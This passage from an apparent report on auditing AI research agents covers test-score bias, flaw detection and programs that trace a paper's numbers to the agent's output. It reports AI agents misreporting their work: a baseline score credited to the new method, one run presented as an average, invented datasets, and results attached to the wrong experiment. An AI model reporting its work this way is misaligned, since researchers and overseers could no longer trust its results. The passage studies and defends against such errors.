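Both systems clearly used the test scores, The AI Scientist v2 more than Agent Laboratory. This is at least partly the fault of the software around the model, which shows the model the test scores when it has to choose. A developer could remove this source of bias by hiding the scores until the end.

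The systems passed some of the other tests. They did not favour datasets on which their own methods did well, and the researchers found no evidence that the systems deliberately reported only flattering measures. Some choices were careless. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82 percent of the runs in which it chose any, regardless of how the list was ordered.

Finally, Luo and colleagues tested whether a model could find such flaws. They used 800 cases, half of which had a flaw, in some cases one the researchers had planted. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about as good as guessing, and 74 percent of the time when it also saw the logs and code. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the chance that a study is free of the flaw from 50 percent to 51 percent if the model saw only the paper, and to 76 percent if it also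 saw the logs and code.

NDTV reports that Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were worth taking seriously. He added that current systems already carry warnings that humans need to oversee them. Both systems are now old, but the comparison between auditing a paper and auditing its records doesn't depend much on which agent wrote the paper.

### Tracing numbers to program output

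One countermeasure is to have a program compare the numbers in a paper with what the agent's code printed. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *OmniScientist*, built this into a research agent that works with raw data such as images, sound recordings and earthquake signals. Before the agent can finish the experiment stage, ordinary code applies several rules:

- At least one program must have run successfully.
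- Every reported number must appear in real program output.
- The agent must have loaded the dataset from disk.
- Corrections for multiple statistical tests must count every test, including those that the agent later dropped.
- The headline finding must come from an analysis that the results support.

The model can't argue its way past these rules, because code applies them without relying on the model's judgment. A later check compares the claims in the manuscript with the recorded analyses. With Claude Sonnet 5, the system produced a complete paper from each of 36 datasets. Two judge models gave the papers an average of 7.7 out of 10 for factual accuracy, the highest of their seven scores, but they gave one paper, on condensed matter, a 1.0. The judges were small models, so a single score is weak evidence, but completing a paper under these rules evidently didn't guarantee that a judge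 would find it accurate.

A number can appear in the output and still be wrong in the paper, because in the output it may refer to a different quantity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results from the papers in *Into the Unknown* by hand. For 158 of them, they found an entry in the agent's files that gave the same value for the quantity described, but they found no such entry for the other 53.

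A simple search of the files for each number accepted all 158 supported results and 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. A result that passes this check has a 76 percent chance of being supported, up from 75 percent before. Li and colleagues' rule searches only printed output, which may contain fewer accidental matches, so it could accept a smaller share of unsupported results.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the agents had mostly attached real results to the wrong experiment rather than inventing them. The count is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because when the researchers changed numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88 percent of the altered numbers also appeared somewhere in the files. If the agents had invented all 53 numbers, we might therefore expect about 47 to appear there by coincidence.

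Individual cases are more convincing. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline, and another presented a single run's result as an average over three runs. But the match for a third paper looks like a coincidence, because the paper reported 1.57 as an overhead factor and the matching entry was the time in seconds that a program step had taken.

To tell such cases apart, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the label on the matching entry:

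score = words in common / √(words in either × words around the number in the paper)

Suppose nine meaningful words surround a number in the paper, the entry's label has four, and three words appear in both. With ten different words in total, the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or 0.32. The program certifies a number if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores for ten slightly altered versions of the number. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because a results file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It did not certify a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, because the best match was a configuration setting.

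The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those had support. It accepted 13 percent of the unsupported results, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 36 percent when given the same evidence as the human labellers. But the program also failed to certify 80 supported results. An agent that rewrote every number that failed this check would risk changing many correct ones, so it is better to have a person review the failures.

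The program also tests the benchmark's ranking without a judge model. On average, it certified 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17 percent for each of the other agents. This supports GPT-6 Astra's lead, though the program checked only four of its papers. Claude Opus 5.5 had just 14 percent certified despite its high integrity score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest this is because the judge looked at only a few headline numbers per paper, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly.

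Tracing numbers also can't catch faults in the program itself, like those the journal's editor found in the 936-agent study. A program that used Claude's first factorization formula would have printed real numbers, and they could all have matched the paper. The rule about loading data from disk might have caught the datasets The AI Scientist v2 invented, but it wouldn't have caught a run that used only part of the original data. Claude Fable 5's "41/41" would have passed the search for matching output, because its program did print that.
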